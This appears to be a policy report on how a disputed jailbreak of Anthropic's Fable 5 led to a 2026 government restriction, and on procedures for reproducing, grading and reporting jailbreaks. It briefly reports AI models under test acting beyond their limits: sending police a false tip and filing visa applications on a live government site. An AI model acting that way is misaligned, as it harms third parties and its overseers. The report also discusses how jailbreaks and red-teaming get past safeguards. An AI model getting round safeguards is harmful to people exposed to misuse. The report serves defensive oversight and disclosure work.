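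Anthropic accepts much of this. On the night of the shutdown, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar power in an essay. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amodei would let the government act on a third-party assessment that a model poses unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

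These arguments justify a fast decision better than a long one. Secrecy can explain why the public saw no evidence, but it is a poor reason for giving the developer only a verbal account, as Anthropic says happened, because the developer has to fix the problem. The case for urgency also weakens over time. If officials have had two weeks to test a technique and still can't show that it enables any serious misuse, that is evidence that *p* is low.

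An administration official made a different argument to Axios, saying that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. The same is true of every developer, so it isn't a reason for the government to restrict one model in particular.

### The case for proportionate restriction

Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Testers' evidence supports the premise that nearly every model has such jailbreaks, but whether deployments would halt depends on what the government's standard was. Officials told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, so they may have meant that a narrow jailbreak is enough only for models at that level. That standard would have exempted most models in June but blocked more and more of them as the industry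 caught up.

With a stated standard, other developers could at least have judged whether their own models might be restricted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* points out that the Commerce Department could have published the nature of the threat, the steps needed to fix it and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, whom Mowshowitz cites, thinks that without such standards, companies compete for approval by trying to please the regulator.

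The loss to defenders is the most concrete objection. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in remarks also quoted by Mowshowitz that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test defences. She warned that the restriction further reduced the already shrinking time to prepare before attackers make full use of such models. Nobody has quantified this loss, so it could be small or larger than everything else in *C*.

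The two cases are compatible if longer and broader restrictions require more proof. A credible verbal report might justify taking one model offline for a weekend, but keeping two models offline for two weeks, including one the jailbreak did not involve, requires much more proof.

### Safety cases

So far, the burden of proof has been on whoever wants to restrict the model, but a safety case puts it on the developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For misuse, the developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Once it is, the developer has to argue that the model's safeguards prevent that harm.

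Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would make. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer completes over time. The developer grades every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Red-teamers who would have been banned may continue, but the developer adds the time they would have needed to get a new account, which a separate team has measured. The result is an estimate of how long the safeguards delay an attacker.

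The developer then turns this delay into a risk:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one (not the defenders' loss above). The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after time *t*. The integral is therefore the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded model and subtracts the value of *R* without any model. The difference is the risk the model adds, and it must stay below a threshold *T* that the developer set in advance.

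The school's algebra assistant makes the calculation easier to follow. Suppose 100 pupils want to hand in a full set of solutions without understanding them, and each gives up after an hour. The school has decided beforehand that the assistant may add at most 20 such pupils. All the numbers are invented:

| Situation | Minutes left after getting past the safeguards | Pupils who succeed | Added by the assistant |
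|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 10 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Safeguards cost 30 minutes | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Narrow jailbreak saves 2 of those minutes | 32 | 27 | 17 |
| Universal jailbreak saves 25 of them | 55 | 65 | 55 |

The safeguards fail in the last two rows, but only the universal jailbreak takes the assistant over the limit, because a pupil who has the solution to exercise 12 still has to work out all the others. A narrow jailbreak could also take it over the limit if the assistant were already closer to it, or if exercise 12 were the one everybody got stuck on.

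The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and buys jailbreaks on the black market when a novice could afford them. If the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to finish their projects.

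This method works poorly for cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm or when there are many routes to it, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. Attackers could use a flaw like Log4Shell to do their damage long before the month was over. The example also excludes skilled attackers and foreign states, which were among the officials' main worries about Mythos.

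They also describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Guessing those parameters cautiously would make it safer, but too many cautious guesses would raise false alarms. Even a rough safety case for Fable 5 would have changed the argument in June, because Anthropic would already have said what level of estimated risk would make it withdraw the model. The dispute could then have been about how much Amazon's technique changed the estimated risk.

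### The legal basis of the June order

The law the Commerce Department used did not require it to produce such an estimate. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export and takes effect without public rulemaking. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly, mostly to control chip sales to particular customers in China, but had never before sent one covering every foreign national. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

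The letter became public on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreigners and didn't name any such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. As the essay describes them, neither provision makes the decision depend on how well a model's safeguards work.

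The essay also argues that using a chatbot may not count as an export. A user abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Officials could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay responds that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the US exclude compiled software, even though skilled people can partly reconstruct its source code. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

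Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter came out, was more sympathetic, calling the legal framework "facially plausible". Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes a model's answers about cyberattacks. On this theory, a ban on all foreign access makes sense only if the model's filters fail to block such answers, so evidence about jailbreaks would matter in court. But the letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which would hardly have been needed if the law already covered such use.

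A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic would probably have won such a case on the merits, but thought that suing would have wrecked its chances of a political settlement.

### What developers have to show now

As of early December 2026, none of the main American or European instruments defines how much jailbreak evidence is enough to restrict a model.

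| Instrument | Force | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Cyber capability |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Compliance and serious systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Risk assessment and whether safeguards work |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Whether companies' own controls work |

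The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, came out a week before Fable 5. It tells agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and lets the director of the NSA decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order sets no test for safeguards and does not mention jailbreaks. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department still required a licence ten days later, under other laws.

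The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates a significant system for reviewing models before release. Officials treated it as more than optional when they told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" it. But agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and Mowshowitz points out that it didn't exist when Fable 5 came out.

European rules call for more evidence about safeguards. Signatories to the code recognise in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that they must keep assessing whether their safeguards work. They will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out systemic risk. According to the law firm BCLP, they also give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. A developer could include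 attack success rates or hours of red-teaming in that report, but the code does not set a passing score for either.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the office can demand information, test models, require better safeguards, impose fines, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider can offer commitments during a formal dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding instead of restricting the model. This gives the office more intermediate steps than the Commerce Department used in June. The office would still have to judge for itself when a jailbreak amounts to a serious systemic risk.

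In the White House accord, six companies agreed to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, so an auditor might well use jailbreaks to test whether they work.

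A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the companies' deadlines as 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. A company could use its standards to state which jailbreaks would make it withdraw a model, but the published commitments don't require it to.

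## How to settle a disputed finding

Everyone who judged the Fable 5 jailbreak in June had a stake in the answer. Anthropic wanted its product back online. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic but also develops its own Nova models, so it had reasons both to protect Fable 5 and to find fault with it. The officials were already quarrelling with Anthropic. Any of them could still have been right, but outsiders had no neutral account to check their claims against.

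### Who reports and who grades

Developers gain from low ratings because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. In their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure, Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers may fear lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned that if a company documents its models' risks, plaintiffs could later use that record to help prove negligence. This gives developers a reason not to answer jailbreak reports, although ignoring a warning could look even worse in court.

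People who report jailbreaks usually gain from high ratings. A bounty hunter earns more if the developer accepts that a technique is universal, and a hacker who wants attention will prefer "jailbroken" to a more modest description. A competitor may want to make the developer's model look unsafe.

Officials may be unable to publish what they know. In June, this meant the public could do little more than choose whom to trust.

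Barton-Cooper and Gleave would themselves benefit from better-paid and more open testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Readers can check much of their criticism against the developers' published terms, but their account of how developers respond to reports rests largely on their own experience.

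### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI gave an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

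Researchers who want to report a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons to OpenAI or Anthropic must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the terms of one that covers biology. Participants may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit. It awards bounties according to an internal grading scale and its "sole criteria and discretion".

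After the June dispute, Anthropic opened a much less restrictive programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5:

| | Biology programme | Cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Confidentiality agreement | Required | None |
| Publishing a jailbreak | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed once Anthropic and the researcher have agreed on the timing |
| Telling other developers | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed |
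| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle cyber reports. There may also be a safety reason, because instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced them. This justifies keeping the instructions secret, but it doesn't justify withholding a technique that no longer works.

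Other reporting channels vary just as much. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*, including systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, which partly explains why so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

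### A procedure in eight steps

No published proposal covers everything that was in dispute in June, so the procedure below combines several. Steps or details without a named source are a synthesis.

**1. The reporter states the exact claim** that the evidence is meant to support. The four possible claims range from the model having produced a single output to the model giving attackers help they could not get elsewhere. The reporter also gives the number of failed attempts, the model version, the product and the active safeguards. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need such details to fix a flaw, but of these, most reporting forms cover only the model's name.

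Stating the claim precisely can end disputes in which people are talking about different things. Sacks's argument depended on the technique unlocking a whole class of attacks, while Anthropic conceded only that it produced a few outputs. A precise claim can't settle whether the model should have refused, which was Moussouris's objection. That question is easier to settle if the developer has already published what it intends to block. Anthropic published a detailed list for Fable 5's cyber classifiers in July, after the dispute was over.

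**2. Sharing the evidence under embargo.** An embargo is an agreement to keep a finding private until a set date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every affected developer and the relevant government bodies to receive the evidence at the same time, with a reasonable period for repairs. In software security, this period was traditionally a few months.

Sharing the prompts and outputs under embargo would have resolved Anthropic's complaint that the evidence was only verbal. Officials may have had secret analysis they could not hand over, but the prompts and outputs came from a private company. Sharing them doesn't guarantee agreement about what they mean. Moussouris, for example, read Amazon's report and saw no bypass.

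The parties should also record when each of them learned of the finding, since it is still unclear when Amazon told Anthropic. These dates help distinguish slow detection from slow reporting. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, an Anthropic model under test sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July in a later incident. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Without the September date, nobody could tell which step had been slow.

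**3. Have a third party reproduce it.** CNAS proposes this step and the next, and would assign both to the government. The testers should not include the reporter or the developer, and they should publish how many attempts they made. Reproduction can settle whether the output was genuine and how reliably the technique works.

A failed reproduction is harder to interpret, since 20 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. The developer may also have changed its classifiers since the report, so it should keep a copy of the system as it was that day.

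**4. Try variants.** The testers of Amazon's technique could have gone on to try it on harder flaws, larger programs and tasks other than repair. Testers should choose the tasks and the number of hours before they start, so that the developer can't stop the search early and call the technique narrow, and critics can't keep demanding more time.

A variant that works on many tasks settles the dispute about breadth. If testers find no such variant, they can conclude only that a team with certain skills failed to extend the technique in a certain number of hours. UK AISI's experience with Fable 5 suggests allowing days rather than hours.

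**5. The testers run the same tasks on other models.** They use a version of the model without safeguards, as FAR.AI has called for, and rival models, which CNAS would also include. Some of the tasks must be ones that only the strongest models can do, as in Mowshowitz's proposed experiment.

In June, Anthropic made the comparison with rivals itself, but outside organisations such as FAR.AI could do it instead. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares 54 models on how well their safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The tracker doesn't measure uplift, but it shows that one outside team can run the same test on many companies' models.

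The comparison can settle whether a model gave attackers help that was new on the day of the test, but people still have to judge how much new help is too much.

**6. Graders should work blind and use a published scale.** They should receive the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them or who reported the jailbreak. An expert grader may still recognise a model's style, but mixing in answers from rival models makes this harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and, when they grade their own models, to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so.

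Blind grading prevents people from marking an answer down because they like the company, but it can't correct a bias in the scale itself. The rule in Anthropic's draft that stops the scoring when capability gain is zero matches the argument the company used to defend Fable 5 a few weeks earlier. The argument may be right, but a company shouldn't be the only one to decide that its argument belongs in the scale.

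**7. Report uncertainty and dissent.** The testers publish a range of plausible ratings, and anyone on the team who disagrees explains why. In a joint report, the NSA and CAISI would have had to explain how their very different reported judgements of Fable 5's safeguards could both be true. Readers could then see whether the agencies disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

**8. Choosing a response and a review date.** CNAS lists options ranging from fixing the jailbreak, to limiting access to verified users, to shutting off public access. The government can also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which is useful even if the model stays online. Any restriction should end on a set date unless officials renew it with new evidence.

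No test can choose between these options, so someone must have the authority to decide. It is often unclear who has that authority, even within companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

### Who could run the procedure

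There are three main proposals for an organisation to handle such reports. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process and meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, coordinate repairs and reward researchers. The third, FLARE-AI, connects AI researchers to an existing system for software flaws.

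| | CNAS's process | Independent clearinghouse | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | CAISI and the NSA | A new third-party organisation | Researchers run the form, and existing organisations handle the reports |
| Who would judge severity | The government | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists | Each organisation that receives the report |
| Main advantage | Access to secret evidence | Independence from any single developer or agency | One report can reach many developers |
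| Main weakness | The government may be a party to the dispute | It does not exist yet | It has no common rating and cannot make anyone respond |

CNAS's process would work best when the evidence is classified or officials have to decide quickly. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls, and the NSA's view contributed to that decision. A developer in a similar dispute would have little reason to consider either agency neutral. CAISI, which still had no permanent leader in November, is also in a weak position to take on more work.

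An independent clearinghouse would be more credible to both sides, provided it had enough money and access. It could also find patterns that no single report reveals. For example, fifty narrow jailbreaks through repair requests would suggest a weakness in how a model's classifiers treat repairs, while one would be little evidence of anything about the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish how often researchers jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long the fixes take.

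FLARE-AI is the only one of the three that people can already try. A reporter must fill in at least six fields and gets a standardised report to send to developers, security bodies and incident databases. One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a notice and assign the flaw a CVE number, the standard reference for software vulnerabilities.

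This route makes most sense for a technique that works on several companies' models. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting such a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, and write that an attack on one system will likely succeed on another. FAR.AI's results suggest this isn't so for well-guarded models. Warning every developer is still sensible, but the warning isn't evidence that all their models are affected.

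The comparison with software is also limited because users of a closed AI model can't install a patch to protect themselves, as software users can. The developer changes the safeguards on its own servers. A public notice therefore matters mostly to other developers, to companies that build products on the model and to people who want to know how well it is protected.

### Speed, secrecy and money

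The eight-step procedure takes time, and an attacker may need only hours. Officials with credible evidence of a serious danger should be able to restrict a model before starting the procedure, as long as they start it the same day and a review follows after a few days. Developers can also act before the grading is finished. Anthropic promised in June to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. But its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, so even a fast response would be too late to prevent the first attack.

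Secrecy makes a dispute harder to settle because an agency can't show classified analysis to an ordinary clearinghouse. It could show the analysis to a few outside experts with security clearances, who could then state publicly whether it supports the government's claim without revealing how the agency got its information. People who distrust the government might distrust the experts too, especially if the agency picked them.

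Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If ten organisations each have a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is 18%. The testers could send the full technique only to those who need it, but a developer left off the list can't protect its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This reduces the damage from publication but doesn't address leaks during the embargo.

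Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that participating developers pay for the testing by funding the bounties. A developer could then threaten to withdraw its money after a bad rating, so the contributions should be fixed years in advance and go into a common fund. Relying on volunteers is also risky. Anthropic has warned, according to the essay, that researchers without a legitimate and well-paid channel may sell jailbreaks on the black market, but its open cyber programme pays nothing.

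Developers can decline to take part. Testers could still examine a public model, but they would have no unsafeguarded version to compare it with. They might also break the developer's usage rules, which usually forbid attempts to get harmful answers. Legal protection for good-faith research would help. Longpre and Appel (2025) called for researcher protections and better reporting systems in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The clearinghouse could also publish which developers had refused. That would put pressure on a company that sells to banks or governments, but probably little on one whose customers like weak safeguards.

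Fear of lawsuits will keep away some developers who don't object to testing. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what failed, and when the company knew about it, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Lawmakers could bar such reports from court, but victims of a real attack might then struggle to prove that the developer had ignored a warning.

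### What exists in December 2026

The White House's executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with industry (Federal Register, 2026). Tech Policy Press lists its tasks as finding and confirming software vulnerabilities and coordinating the repairs. It could handle a flaw that a jailbroken model discovered, but its listed tasks don't include rating the jailbreak, so it isn't the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

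In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes this as a more active stance by the administration. The task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process, which Hoefer expects to include jailbreaks. The process would bring more reports to the government, but the announcements don't provide for an independent team to check them or for outside researchers to submit their own.

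The same week, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and report near misses, which would also help after a jailbreak. But they define a control incident as one in which the agent takes significant actions without instruction. A jailbreak usually falls outside this definition because a person is directing the model.

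FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July and could send reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share information about jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask them to publish how much they use it. Neither CNAS's permanent process nor an independent clearinghouse appears to exist yet. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what to report, when and how, after an AI system breaks out of its limits.

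If Amazon's researchers found the same technique today, they could submit it through Anthropic's open programme. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but Anthropic itself would still decide whether this one was significant.
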